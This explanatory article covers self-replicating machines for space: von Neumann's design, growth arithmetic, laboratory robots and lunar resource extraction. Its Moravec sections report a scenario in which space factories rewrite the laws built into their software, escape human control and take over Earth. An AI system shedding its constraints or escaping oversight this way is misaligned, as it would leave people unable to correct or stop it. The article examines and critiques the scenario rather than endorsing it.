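# Self-reproducing machines in space: materials, energy, growth, and whether they could outpace humanity

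## The claim and where it comes from

A self-reproducing machine, or replicator, builds working copies of itself from materials around it. Plants and animals do this, but no engineer has yet built a machine that does it from raw rock. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of mid-century work on the problem, recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann had an abstract design for a self-reproducing machine by 1948. The word "replicator" also covers a group of machines that can copy the whole group even though no single member can copy itself. A mine, a smelter, a machine shop and the robots that tend them could together count as one replicator.

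Some writers expect self-reproducing machines to do best away from Earth. In their scenario, robot factories on the Moon and the asteroids mine the local rock, run on sunlight or the heat of a planet's interior, build more factories, and improve their own designs so quickly that people fall behind for good. Several authors contributed parts of this scenario over most of a century, and they disagreed about its outcome.

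### Moravec's factories in the asteroids

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, combined most of the elements of the claim. He described solar-powered machines that would prospect the asteroids and bring ore to enormous automatic plants open to space. The plants would produce metals, semiconductors and plastics. Robots would make these into components, and the components into more robots and plants, while broken machines would be recycled as scrap. If the machines reproduce faster than they wear out, the whole system grows exponentially, and whoever owns even a small share of the output gets very rich.

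If each factory builds b new factories a year, and a fraction d of all factories wears out each year, the number of factories N changes at the rate dN/dt = (b − d)N. It grows exponentially when b is larger than d and declines exponentially when b is smaller. Suppose each factory builds a new one every two years, so b = 0.5. The population then doubles every 2.3 years if d = 0.2, but every 14 years if d = 0.45. Moravec is right that the factories would multiply exponentially if they were built faster than they wore out, but this doesn't show that they would multiply quickly. A net gain of 5 per cent a year is also exponential, and some national economies achieve it. His passage on the asteroids gives no figure for either rate.

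Moravec's argument centres on space mostly because keeping people there is expensive. Moravec compared the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon for forty billion dollars, with the Viking landers, which reached Mars for one billion. The first space industries would be conventional, with people supervising machines. But every worker in space needs a great deal of life-support equipment, so as the machines improve, it would become cheaper to send fewer workers per machine. Once space industry needed no people at all, its physical growth would speed up. A second acceleration would come once the machines were cleverer than people and used their discoveries to make themselves cleverer still. They would spread into the universe, "leaving us behind in a figurative cloud of dust".

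These accelerations depend on AI to different degrees. Moravec thought the economics of automation would favour robot factories in space even before machines reached human competence, so a fairly stupid replicator is enough to start the physical growth. Outpacing people intellectually requires machines at or above the human level, and his predicted dates for those changed repeatedly. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) hoped for them within about a decade. In the asteroid essay, he argued for 2010 by analogy with the pace of animal evolution.

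By the 1990s the predicted date was 2030 to 2040. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a future in which robots do all the work on Earth, while human voters live off taxes on robot companies and control those companies through laws written into their software. High taxes on large or dangerous plants and the need for ever bigger research projects drive the companies' research divisions into space. Each division starts from a seed, the first set of equipment sent from Earth, which lands on an asteroid or a small moon and uses local material to grow into a self-reproducing factory of almost any size.

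In Moravec's scenario, trouble begins when a parent company on Earth goes bankrupt and its space division carries on without customers, taxes or voters. The laws in the division's software seldom apply to what it meets in space, and they matter less and less as it rewrites itself. Moravec expected such divisions to get ahead more by rebuilding themselves than by making copies. This is directed redesign, in which the machines, or the software that runs them, deliberately design their successors. The alternative is blind evolution, in which change comes from random copying errors and selection, without a designer. Redesign can change materials abruptly, as radio engineers did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors in the same circuit, whereas an animal species cannot suddenly switch to an iron skeleton. Moravec thought selection would continue despite this foresight, because prototypes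 reveal only short-term problems, even a superintelligence will misjudge things more complex than itself, and the entities that misjudge badly will die out.

The best-known phrase comes from *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for Wired, in which Moravec said that an orphaned research division becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". By Platt's account, such machines would soon convert all the local material into more machines and use all the available sunlight, and eventually they would turn to Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, adding that the takeover would be swift and painless. Two of the article's strongest statements are in Platt's words rather than direct quotations: that the robots could build everything they needed from local ores and solar energy, and that people would find the resulting intelligence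 incomprehensible. The first goes further than the 1993 essay, which describes the seed growing on local material and energy but does not say that it could make every part.

The ending changes too. In 1978 the machines outgrow people and carry human culture and genetic records with them. In 1993 Earth is a protected reserve, perhaps with robot companies under orders to defend it. In 1995 Earth is gone. The engineering doesn't explain these differences. The objections Platt collected hardly concern the engineering either, and none was about whether a factory on an asteroid could make its own bearings and computer chips. The mathematician Roger Penrose found some of Moravec's ideas "horrific", and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

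### Older ideas, and the question of planetary heat

According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of the theme in early twentieth-century science and fiction, two works from 1929 already contain much of this. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes about ten miles across, built largely from asteroid material, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants. The globes would reproduce, and as their numbers rose they would compete for sunlight and asteroid material. In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata*, machines design their own offspring and eventually replace humanity. Moravec's factories compete for resources like Bernal's globes and design their successors like Wright's machines.

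The physicist Freeman Dyson described self-reproducing machines in a 1970 lecture, eight years before Moravec's asteroid essay. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his thought experiments at length. In one, a small rocket takes a machine to Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn. The machine multiplies, using dirt in the ice as building material and sunlight, about a ninetieth as strong as at Earth, for power. Its offspring are miniature solar sailboats that each carry a block of ice to Mars, where the falling ice warms the planet and feeds new oceans. In another, a machine in Earth's deserts builds itself mainly out of silicon and aluminium from ordinary rock and generates electricity. Its descendants could easily produce a hundred times the power output of the United States at the time.

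Dyson was interested in the cost of equipment, which he blamed for the failure of solar power to spread. A machine that builds its own successors seems to avoid this problem, because once someone has the prototype, the land and the sunshine, "the rest comes free". *More Recent Developments*, a survey of work since the 1960s, reports that by 1979 he was asking whether such machines might overturn the assumptions of economists and sociologists, and that he said he did not know. In his stories, people keep control of the machines. The desert machine may multiply only after lawmakers allow it, and it has to restore the landscape of any site it abandons. Engineers soon followed him, and NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) contains a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon.

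All of these machines with a stated power source run on sunlight, including the one on Enceladus. The idea of running replicators on a planet's internal heat has no clear originator. *The Utility Of Geothermal Energy On Mars* (Fogg, 1996) examines planetary heat seriously, but for human settlers who want to stay on Mars and support themselves there. Someone later applied the idea to replicators, or several people did so independently. The idea has to be judged on the physics because there is no founding argument to examine.

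### Doubling, and what can slow it

The mathematician Edward Moore had already proposed a commercial use for von Neumann's theory in *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore 1956). Von Neumann's machine would assemble its copy from finished parts in a stock room. Moore wanted one that could sit on a beach, extract magnesium and other elements from sea water, air and sand, and run on sunlight. Owners would harvest the machines for their metal as farmers harvest cotton. He proposed judging designs by one measure, the time a population of the machines takes to double. A design would be very successful if this took six months or a year, but a poor investment if it took as long as money does to double at compound interest.

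This is the doubling time, the time in which the total mass or output of the machines doubles. If N0 is the starting amount, T the doubling time and t the time elapsed, then

N = N0 × 2^(t/T).

One machine with a doubling time of one year becomes 8 machines after three years, 1,024 after ten, and 1,073,741,824 after thirty, which is where Moore got his figure of more than a billion. With a doubling time of five years, there would be 64 machines after thirty years.

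A related quantity, the generation time, is the time from a machine's completion to the completion of its first copy. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, an engineering paper on lunar replicators, measures growth in generations. If each machine makes x offspring per generation, the population grows as (1 + x)^n over n generations. With one offspring per machine and no losses, the doubling time equals the generation time. If each machine could build three copies in parallel in the same period, the population would quadruple every generation, and the doubling time would be half a generation.

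The formula holds only while T stays constant, and Moore saw several reasons why it might not. Some machines in every generation fail. As the machines multiply, they block one another's sunlight, so Moore's needed wheels or a propeller to move apart. Larger machines also take longer to reproduce, because the energy needed to make a machine rises with its mass, roughly the cube of its length, while the sunlight it catches rises only with its area, the square of its length. Moore therefore wanted his machines small, or at least thin, and he pointed out that algae on a pond double in less than a week while a sequoia may need centuries.

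Incomplete closure also limits growth. Closure is the share of what a replicator needs, including materials, parts, energy and instructions, that it can supply itself, and it is usually measured by mass. Whatever the replicator cannot make has to come from Earth as an imported part, which engineers often call a "vitamin". Suppose a 100-tonne factory with 95 per cent closure doubles every year. After ten years there are 102,400 tonnes of machinery, of which 102,300 are new and have required 5,115 tonnes of parts from Earth, half of them in the last year. The imports grow as fast as the factories do, so launch capacity eventually limits growth.

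The same arithmetic can be used to check forecasts. In 2016 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told an audience that trillions of self-replicating robot factories would be at work in the asteroid belt in 2050. Futurism reported this under the headline *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, although Schmidhuber put the colonisation of the galaxy a few million years later. Even one trillion factories is about 2^40, so a single factory would have to double forty times. If the first factory had started work on the day of the talk, the number would have had to double about every ten months. If the first one starts in 2030, the number has to double every six months, the fast end of the range Moore called very successful, for twenty years without a shortage of anything.

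### Four meanings of "outpace"

Replicators could outpace humanity in four senses, and arguments about them tend to slide from one to another.

Self-reproducing machines could outpace humanity by commanding more mass and energy than the human economy does, or merely by growing faster in percentage terms, which is much easier. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, so the 100-tonne factory, which doubles every year, grows faster from the day it starts. After ten years, however, it would still weigh only about 100,000 tonnes, roughly as much as one large aircraft carrier.

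Faster technical change is separate from self-reproduction. Moore's machines would have multiplied enormously without any technical change, because he wanted every generation to follow the same blueprints to avoid mutations that might bring in undesirable traits. Technical change could also speed up without factories copying themselves. In a keynote speech covered in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, Schmidhuber expected AI systems to learn to improve their own learning algorithms, which software could do on Earth.

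The last sense is escape from human control, which requires neither size nor speed. Moravec's research division escapes when its owner goes bankrupt, before it has outgrown anyone. Moore's machines, by contrast, were to double every year and still swim to the harvesting station. Whether people could lose control of replicators is therefore a separate question from how quickly they could double or how much they could build.

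### What the scenario assumes

For machines in space to leave people behind in all four senses, the following have to hold.

1. A machine, or a group of machines, can build a complete working copy of itself and pass on the instructions for the next copy.
2. The Moon and the asteroids contain the necessary elements, and machines can separate them from solid rock and from regolith, the loose broken rock and dust on the surface.
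3. Sunlight or planetary heat delivers enough power to cover the embodied energy of each new factory, meaning the energy needed to turn raw rock into finished machinery, and delivers it quickly.
4. Closure is so high that imported parts do not hold growth down to the rate at which Earth can launch them.
5. Software can run the mining, manufacture and repair for years without people on the spot.
6. The doubling time, after breakdowns, is short compared with that of the human economy, and it stays short through dozens of doublings.
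7. The machines' designs improve from one generation to the next, by directed redesign or blind evolution, faster than human engineers improve theirs.
8. People can no longer follow what the machines are doing, or can follow it and still cannot stop them.

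## How a machine can copy itself

According to an old argument, no machine can build a complete copy of itself. The machine would need a complete description of itself. Because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which included the lunar factory design, lists several similar arguments. Some people hold that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line makes cars, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Others ask how a machine that examines itself, instead of storing a description, could examine the part that does the examining.

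Von Neumann calculated how much space a machine's full description would take up. For a machine that occupies a rectangle of α × β squares on a grid, the description lists the state of every square and six numbers for the rectangle's size and position. A punctuation mark follows every state and number, which makes 2αβ + 12 entries. If each entry takes up one square, a machine of 1,000 squares needs a description of 2,012 squares, which doesn't fit inside it. Making the machine bigger doesn't help, because the description grows too.

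But organisms reproduce all the time, and over many generations some have had descendants far more complex than themselves, so the argument must be wrong somewhere.

### A tape used twice

In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, von Neumann described a machine that escapes the regress. It sits in a reservoir of loose parts and has three working units and a tape. The constructor, A, can build any machine X if it receives a description of X. The copier, B, can duplicate any description, much as an office machine of the time read a punched tape and punched a second one. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off. The tape carries the description, written φ(X). One cycle goes like this:

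1. C starts A, which reads the tape as instructions and builds the machine X.
2. C starts B, which goes over the same tape again and duplicates it mark by mark, without acting on any of the instructions.
3. C inserts the duplicate tape into X and releases X as a separate machine.

Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, writes the scheme as a few short formulas. With an arrow for "builds", they are

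A + φ(X) → X

B + φ(X) → φ(X)

(A + B + C) + φ(X) → X + φ(X).

X can be any machine, so let X be A + B + C. The last line becomes

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

and the machine has produced a copy of itself with its own tape.

The regress never starts because the tape describes only A, B and C, not itself. B makes the new machine's tape by copying the marks on the original without interpreting them. The description can be longer than the machine it describes because it only has to be attached to the machine, and a copier of fixed size can work its way along a tape of any length.

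In the last substitution, X includes the units that build X. Von Neumann argued that this isn't circular, because he had specified A, B and C to work for any X before he chose a particular one. An engineer could build A, B and C first, then write their description and attach it.

Von Neumann thought that having B copy the machine directly, without a tape, would usually fail because a working machine reacts when something probes it. B would change the original while trying to record it. A tape avoids this problem because it does not react when B reads it.

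Living cells use the same logic, both reading DNA to make proteins and copying it for the daughter cell. Von Neumann compared his tape to a gene, and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material, some years before biologists worked out how DNA replicates. His scheme nevertheless had little influence on molecular biology, according to *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020).

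### Which changes are inherited

Von Neumann then added another machine, D, to the description. D plays no part in copying and could be a drill, a solar panel or anything else the owner wants. The tape is now φ(A + B + C + D), and the machine builds D along with a copy of itself.

Suppose D is a drill and the tape gives its length as 10 centimetres. If a fault changes this entry to 12, A builds the next machine with a 12-centimetre drill, B copies the changed entry, and every later generation has the longer drill. If somebody fits a longer drill to the parent without changing the tape, the offspring still gets a 10-centimetre drill. If B miscopies the entry as 12, the offspring also has a 10-centimetre drill, because A has already built it from the correct tape. But the offspring carries the faulty copy, so the longer drill first appears in its own offspring.

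Most random changes do harm. If the entry for B is altered, the offspring may get a copier that doesn't work and be unable to reproduce. But changes confined to D leave the copying machinery intact, so errors can accumulate in that part of the tape without stopping reproduction. Taylor considers this an important advantage of the design. How much copying errors would change a population of factories depends on their rate and on selection.

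### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann wanted machines that could improve over generations, and he suspected that only fairly elaborate ones could. He used "complication" to mean the difficulty of what a machine can do, not how intricate it looks. He argued that below some minimum level of complication, a machine that makes machines will always make simpler ones, as a lathe does when it makes bolts. Above that level, machines can make their equals, and even machines more capable than themselves.

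This was a conjecture, and von Neumann said he had no exact measure of complication. In 1949 he guessed that with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum would be in the millions of parts. His later design on a grid was smaller, at roughly 200,000 squares for the machine and its tape by Taylor and Dorin's figure, although grid squares and mechanical parts are not really comparable.

Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that von Neumann's threshold applied to copying that can lead to evolution, and that he regarded the way crystals grow, by repeating their own pattern, as trivial copying. Crystals are very simple, so the threshold can't be a minimum for copying of any kind, though people often take it to be one.

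Von Neumann's A is a universal constructor, which can build any machine that the available parts allow. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, concluded that universal construction is sufficient for self-reproduction but unnecessary, and presented a much simpler pattern that copies itself from a description circulating in a loop. A self-reproducing factory on the Moon wouldn't have to be a universal constructor either. It would only have to make everything on its own parts list, which is a question of closure.

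### The sea of parts and the grid

Von Neumann worked on two versions of his machine, and they support different conclusions.

In von Neumann's earlier version, the machine floats among components that engineers would mostly recognise: girders, muscle-like elements that contract, organs that weld or cut, and simple switches. It picks up a part and tests what kind it is. If the tape calls for that part, the machine joins it to the growing copy; otherwise, it throws the part back. Von Neumann described this version only informally and left fuel and energy for later. He also conceded that by assuming the parts, he had set aside perhaps the more important half of the problem, which is how to make them out of real matter. NASA raised the same objection, that the machine is given fairly advanced parts instead of having to make them.

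The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested the other version because it would allow proofs. It replaces the sea with an endless sheet of squares, each in one of 29 states. All the squares update at once, and each one's next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Most squares start in a passive state. The machine is a pattern of active squares that extends an arm into the passive region and, following its tape, switches squares there into the states that make up the copy. It then copies the tape and starts the new pattern.

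The first computer implementation of this design, somewhat simplified, came about forty years later. Freitas and Merkle report that its programmer, Umberto Pesavento, could show the constructor working but lacked the computing power to run a whole cycle of reproduction. Taylor and Dorin show a full implementation from 2008.

The grid shows that a self-copying machine involves no logical contradiction, but it settles very little about engineering because its squares have no weight, never wear out and need no smelting. As NASA observed, construction on the grid is a kind of information processing, and even moving an object means deleting it in one place and recreating it in another.

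Self-copying computer programs are even less like a factory. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that they copy the description of an organism but not the means of producing it, because the rules of the simulated world produce it. These programs also don't build the computers they run on.

### Copying by self-inspection

Richard Laing, a computer scientist, showed in the 1970s that a machine can copy itself without a ready-made description of itself. In the version that NASA summarises, the machine first follows a built-in routine to make a small, partly independent analyser. The analyser crawls over the parent and identifies each component and its position, so no part of the machine has to take in the whole at once. The parent then builds a duplicate from the analyser's report. *Automation self-reference* (Laing, 1977) presents a machine of this kind as a counterexample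 to a conjecture of von Neumann's. The proof concerns an abstract machine in a world where an analyser can identify every part. That assumption is optimistic for a real machine with sealed motors and processors.

Freitas and Merkle note that a machine copied by inspection passes on characteristics it acquired during its life. If the parent has been fitted with a longer drill, the offspring gets one too. It would presumably also get the parent's bent girder, unless something corrected the inspection report first. Copying from a stored tape protects the design from wear and tear, and NASA preferred it as the main method for a real factory. NASA still saw a use for inspection in repair, since a machine could compare its present structure with its stored description to find discrepancies.

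### What researchers have built

Self-copying is easy if the machine starts with sufficiently advanced parts. Von Neumann warned about this, and NASA gave an extreme example in which a working industrial robot stands beside a row of others that are complete except for a fuse. The robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour. There are now two working robots, but nearly all the work of making the second was done before the first added the fuse. At the other extreme, NASA imagined a machine that could copy itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms. Every physical demonstration falls somewhere between these extremes, so it is useful to ask what parts each one used and who supplied them.

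Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, built self-copying models from wooden blocks. In the simplest, from 1957, two kinds of block, A and B, lay loose in a channel too low for them to pass one another. Shaking the channel made them collide, but they never linked up by themselves. If Penrose first put in a pair hooked together as A-B, the pair tilted the blocks that struck it, and they hooked together as A-B too. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. His later models copied longer chains, including one of four units, and used hooks and release mechanisms to separate the finished copy from the original. In all these models, the shape of the chain is the information and the shaking supplies the energy, with no constructor or tape. Most of the ingenuity is in the shape of the blocks, which Penrose designed and supplied.

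*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published in Nature, presented Cornell University robots that actively assembled their copies. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the university's account, describes cubes about four inches on a side. Each cube is cut along a diagonal so its halves can swivel, and electromagnets on its faces grip or release other cubes. A tower of four cubes bends over and sets one of its cubes on the table. The remaining three fetch new cubes from "feeding stations" and stack them on the first, and the half-built copy helps by standing itself up. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that a complete copy takes two and a half minutes.

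If every robot could keep up that pace, one robot would become 16.8 million in an hour, after 24 doublings. The experimenters would have had to make nearly all of the 67 million cubes in those robots. Each cube came with a motor and a microprocessor, as Weiss reported in Science News, and with the complete replication program already loaded. The robot therefore didn't have to copy its instructions, which is half of von Neumann's scheme. It also drew its power from contacts in the table. Hod Lipson, who led the work, regarded self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. His group gave the example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest and abysmally in deep space.

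More than twenty years later, the parts are still factory-made. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes robots built by Lipson's laboratory, now at Columbia University. Each module consists of two triangular segments with two motorised joints, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. A parent of three or five modules collects the same number of loose ones, which fold into a second robot while still attached and then break away. The parent keeps all its original modules, hence "budding". A person steered the parent to every module and judged by eye whether the magnets had caught. The team reports one success with each body shape and has not yet tested whether the offspring can reproduce. The robots are less autonomous than the Cornell towers, but they work in a less prepared setting, since their modules are scattered around instead of placed at feeding stations.

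*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes another Columbia project, in which robots grow by adding magnetic bars. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six loose bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster on a gentle downhill slope. In other trials, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it, and one robot helped a flat arrangement of bars become a tetrahedron, which is the closest the system comes to reproduction. Operators controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. The team's definition of robot metabolism allows robots to take in energy and material, but the material has to be robots or robot parts, so a robot that took in rock would not meet it.

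In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported self-replication in "xenobots", small clumps of living frog cells. The clumps swam around a dish and swept loose frog cells into piles, some of which developed into new clumps that could do the same. The lines died out after a few generations. The researchers supplied the loose cells, which frogs had made. Xenobots show that very simple behaviour can produce copies when the parts are capable enough, but a frog cell is far more advanced than any part of the Cornell cubes, and it offers no way to make a motor.

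The Cornell robot could put itself together but could make none of its parts. The RepRap project worked on making the parts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started it in 2005 to develop a desktop 3D printer that prints parts for further printers. Its early machines could print roughly half of their own parts by number, not counting fasteners. The share by mass was probably lower, since the printed parts were plastic and the rods and motors largely metal. People bought the motors, electronics, rods and plastic feedstock, and assembled the printer. A factory in space has to make its parts, assemble them and produce the feedstock.

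*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) mentions a proposal to define self-reproduction as producing exponentially many copies when building blocks are available in excess. Laboratory robots may well meet that definition soon, because assembling good modules mostly requires reliable docking and control. The Moon has no such supply of building blocks. As a rough measure of difficulty, NASA used the length of the shortest program that can do the copying, which it estimated at about a million bits for von Neumann's grid machine and up to a trillion for a lunar factory that starts from soil. The second figure is little more than an educated guess, but the gap makes sense because a factory that starts from soil needs instructions for making every part as well as for assembling them.

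Machines have copied themselves from ready-made parts in the laboratory, with people on hand. No one has demonstrated a machine that copies itself from rock. Physics allows it, since human industry already turns rock into motors and processors, but that takes millions of workers and specialised plants around the world. To make a single Cornell cube from raw ground, a replicator would have to refine metal for the windings and magnet cores, make an insulator to coat the wire, produce a plastic or a substitute for the shell, and manufacture a working microprocessor.

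## Getting materials from the Moon and the asteroids

The copper in a Cornell cube's motor windings came from ore, which is rock that holds enough of a useful material, in a convenient enough form, to be worth extracting. Copper mines typically dig rock containing around half a per cent copper, roughly a hundred times the average for the Earth's crust. Hot water did most of the concentrating as it seeped through huge volumes of rock, dissolved traces of copper and deposited them where it cooled. Rain made bauxite, the ore of aluminium, by washing most other elements out of tropical soils.

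The word "ore" is misleading on the Moon because few of the processes that concentrate metals on Earth happened there. Some elements did separate as the young Moon's molten rock cooled. Light crystals rich in calcium and aluminium floated up to form the pale highlands, and lava later filled the dark plains, or maria, with rock richer in iron and titanium. The last liquid to solidify took up the elements that fit badly into common crystals. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites 180 parts per million of neodymium, a metal used in strong magnets, for deposits of this kind, compared with less than 8 in carbon-rich asteroids. Some craters near the poles also hold ice. But nobody has found a copper deposit on the Moon, so a factory that needs copper would have to extract it from more or less ordinary lunar soil.

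### What the rock contains

China's Chang'e-5 and Chang'e-6 missions returned the newest lunar soil samples, from the near side in 2020 and the far side in 2024. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned grains of the carbon-rich asteroid Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned a sample of Bennu, a similar asteroid, in 2023. No mission has returned a sample of a metallic asteroid, so those figures come from iron meteorites. All figures are rounded percentages by mass. In the lunar column, the figures for common elements come from Chang'e-5 soil, while those for carbon and the scarce elements listed below it are typical of lunar soils.

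| Element | Lunar mare soil | Metallic asteroid | Carbon-rich asteroid (Ryugu, Bennu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 41 | trace | 40–45 |
| Silicon | 20 | trace | 11 |
| Iron | 17 | about 90 | 19 |
| Calcium | 8 | trace | 1 |
| Aluminium | 6 | trace | 1 |
| Magnesium | 4 | trace | 10 |
| Titanium | 3 | trace | under 0.1 |
| Nickel | about 0.02 | 5–10 or more | 1 |
| Carbon | 0.01 | under 0.2 | 4–5 |
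| Hydrogen | 0.005 | trace | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0.005–0.01 | trace | 0.16 (Ryugu), 0.25 (Bennu) |
| Copper | 0.001 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chlorine | 0.002 | trace | 0.01–0.07 |
| **Mainly lacks** | carbon, nitrogen, hydrogen, copper, chlorine | almost everything but iron, nickel and cobalt | free metal, aluminium, titanium, copper |

Chang'e-6 soil is about 13 per cent iron and 7 per cent aluminium, which is less iron and more aluminium than Chang'e-5 soil contains. Neither difference would affect a factory much. Lunar soil's serious shortages are in the elements that boil away easily. A tonne of it contains about 100 grams of carbon, while a tonne of the asteroid Bennu contains about 46 kilograms. Bennu also contains small grains of ordinary salt that could supply chlorine.

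Carbon-rich asteroids are also the most common kind, making up more than three quarters of the total according to Jensen (2023) in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, compared with about 8 per cent for metallic ones. But most of the iron in Ryugu and Bennu is in clays, oxides and sulphides, so a factory there would still have to separate it chemically. Jensen's design avoids most of that work by melting the rock into glass for beams and tiles, with metal as a by-product. This suits a large building better than a machine with many motors, which need metal.

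### Taking the oxygen out

Nearly all the oxygen in lunar soil is bound to silicon and metals, so most extraction routes remove the oxygen and leave the metal behind. The fifth route in the table, carbonyl refining, starts with metal that is not bound to oxygen. Only the first energy figure comes from a test. The others are idealised calculations from standard heats of reaction and cell voltages, with no allowance for heat losses, pumps or failed batches.

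| Route | Feed | Temperature | Products | Must be recycled or replaced | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molten regolith electrolysis | any regolith | 1,400–1,700 °C | oxygen, iron, silicon, aluminium | electrodes | 104–150 kWh per kg of oxygen |
| FFC Cambridge process | any regolith, unmelted | about 950 °C | oxygen, mixed metal powder | calcium chloride, anodes | at least 10 kWh per kg of oxygen |
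| Carbothermal reduction | silicate minerals | 1,600–1,650 °C | oxygen, silicon | carbon or methane | 15–20 kWh per kg of oxygen |
| Hydrogen reduction | ilmenite | about 900 °C | oxygen, iron | hydrogen | about 30 kWh per kg of oxygen |
| Carbonyl refining | nickel-iron | 55–175 °C | pure nickel, iron, cobalt | carbon monoxide | about 1 kWh per kg of metal |

Molten regolith electrolysis needs no reagents. Heaters melt the soil, and a current passes through the melt between two electrodes. Oxygen bubbles off at one, and metals and silicon collect at the other. Once the current is flowing, it also keeps the melt hot. Each oxygen molecule has to give up four electrons, which fixes the charge needed per kilogram, so the energy depends only on the voltage V:

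E = 3.35 × V kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen,

provided no current goes to waste. Splitting silica takes about 1.5 volts at these temperatures, so the minimum is around 5 kilowatt-hours.

In the largest test so far, at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in late 2024, Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues loaded 25 kilograms of simulated lunar soil into a reactor built by the Houston company Lunar Resources and ran it in a vacuum chamber, under Earth's gravity. After two days of heating and nine hours of electrolysis at 45 volts and 210 amps, they had 575 grams of oxygen, according to *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026). That is 2.3 per cent of the soil's mass, or about a twentieth of the oxygen in it. The team presented the results in July 2026 in *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*.

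Toro Medina and colleagues state an efficiency equivalent to 104 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, while the formula gives 151 at a steady 45 volts, excluding the two days of preheating. Both are more than twenty times the minimum. The current released oxygen efficiently, since 210 amps can release at most 63 grams an hour and the team measured an average of about 70, which suggests the current sometimes ran higher. Most of the voltage went into heating the melt. A bigger reactor has less surface area relative to its volume and would lose less heat, so it should need less energy per kilogram.

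The test showed less about the metal, which matters more for a replicator than the oxygen. The reduced material solidified inside the reactor, and the team cut out a core sample to study. They list feeding, emptying and reusing the reactor as future work.

The space company Blue Origin has gone further towards separating the metals. Vlada Stamenkovic, who leads the work, told Marks (2026) that his team can extract iron first, then silicon, then aluminium by adjusting the voltage. Blue Origin (2023) reported purifying the silicon to more than 99.999 per cent, which is pure enough for solar cells. The company planned a demonstration for 2026 in which a set of vacuum chambers would turn simulated soil into a finished solar cell without human handling. It has modelled lunar gravity only by computer, and gravity matters because bubbles have to rise through the melt. Blue Origin has since announced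 an oxygen reactor called Air Pioneer, but BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *US space firm Blue Origin just extracted oxygen from Moon dust* includes no yield or energy figure.

Electrolysis of molten soil needs no reagents, but it still needs scarce materials for the electrodes, because the white-hot melt corrodes them. One promising anode, which Faber and co-workers tested on simulated soil, has a zirconia shell with platinum inside. A lunar factory couldn't easily replace either material.

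### Routes that borrow a reagent

The FFC Cambridge process, named after its inventors Fray, Farthing and Chen, extracts oxygen without melting the rock. The operator puts solid regolith at the negative electrode in a bath of molten calcium chloride. The current strips oxygen from the grains, and the salt carries it to the other electrode. By the formula, a cell at 3 volts uses 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen. *Characterization of metal products from the molten salt electrolysis* (Schild, Lomax and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work removed up to 96 per cent of the oxygen from simulated mare soil. The Kennedy reactor removed only about 5 per cent from its soil. But the FFC product is a powder of mixed metals and alloys that needs further separation. Schild and colleagues measured the metallic products from simulated highland soil.

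The weak point is the salt, because calcium chloride is almost two thirds chlorine, which is scarce on the Moon. If every tonne of metal powder left the bath with 10 kilograms of salt that the factory failed to wash off, 6.4 kilograms of chlorine would be lost. At a concentration of 20 parts per million, replacing it would take all the chlorine in 320 tonnes of regolith. *Mini-ROXY* (Seidel, Monchieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact demonstrator that uses a fluoride salt instead. Fluorine is also scarce on the Moon, and NASA's 1980 factory design needed it too, for the hydrofluoric acid used to dissolve rock.

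Carbothermal reduction uses carbon to pull oxygen off silicon. In one version that Ellery describes, methane reacts with the mineral enstatite at 1,600 °C:

MgSiO₃ + 2CH₄ → Si + MgO + 2CO + 4H₂

The carbon monoxide then reacts with hydrogen over a nickel catalyst to make methane and water. Electrolysis splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen. The factory stores the oxygen and reuses the hydrogen and methane. Some gas leaks and some carbon stays in the slag, although in principle the factory would lose nothing.

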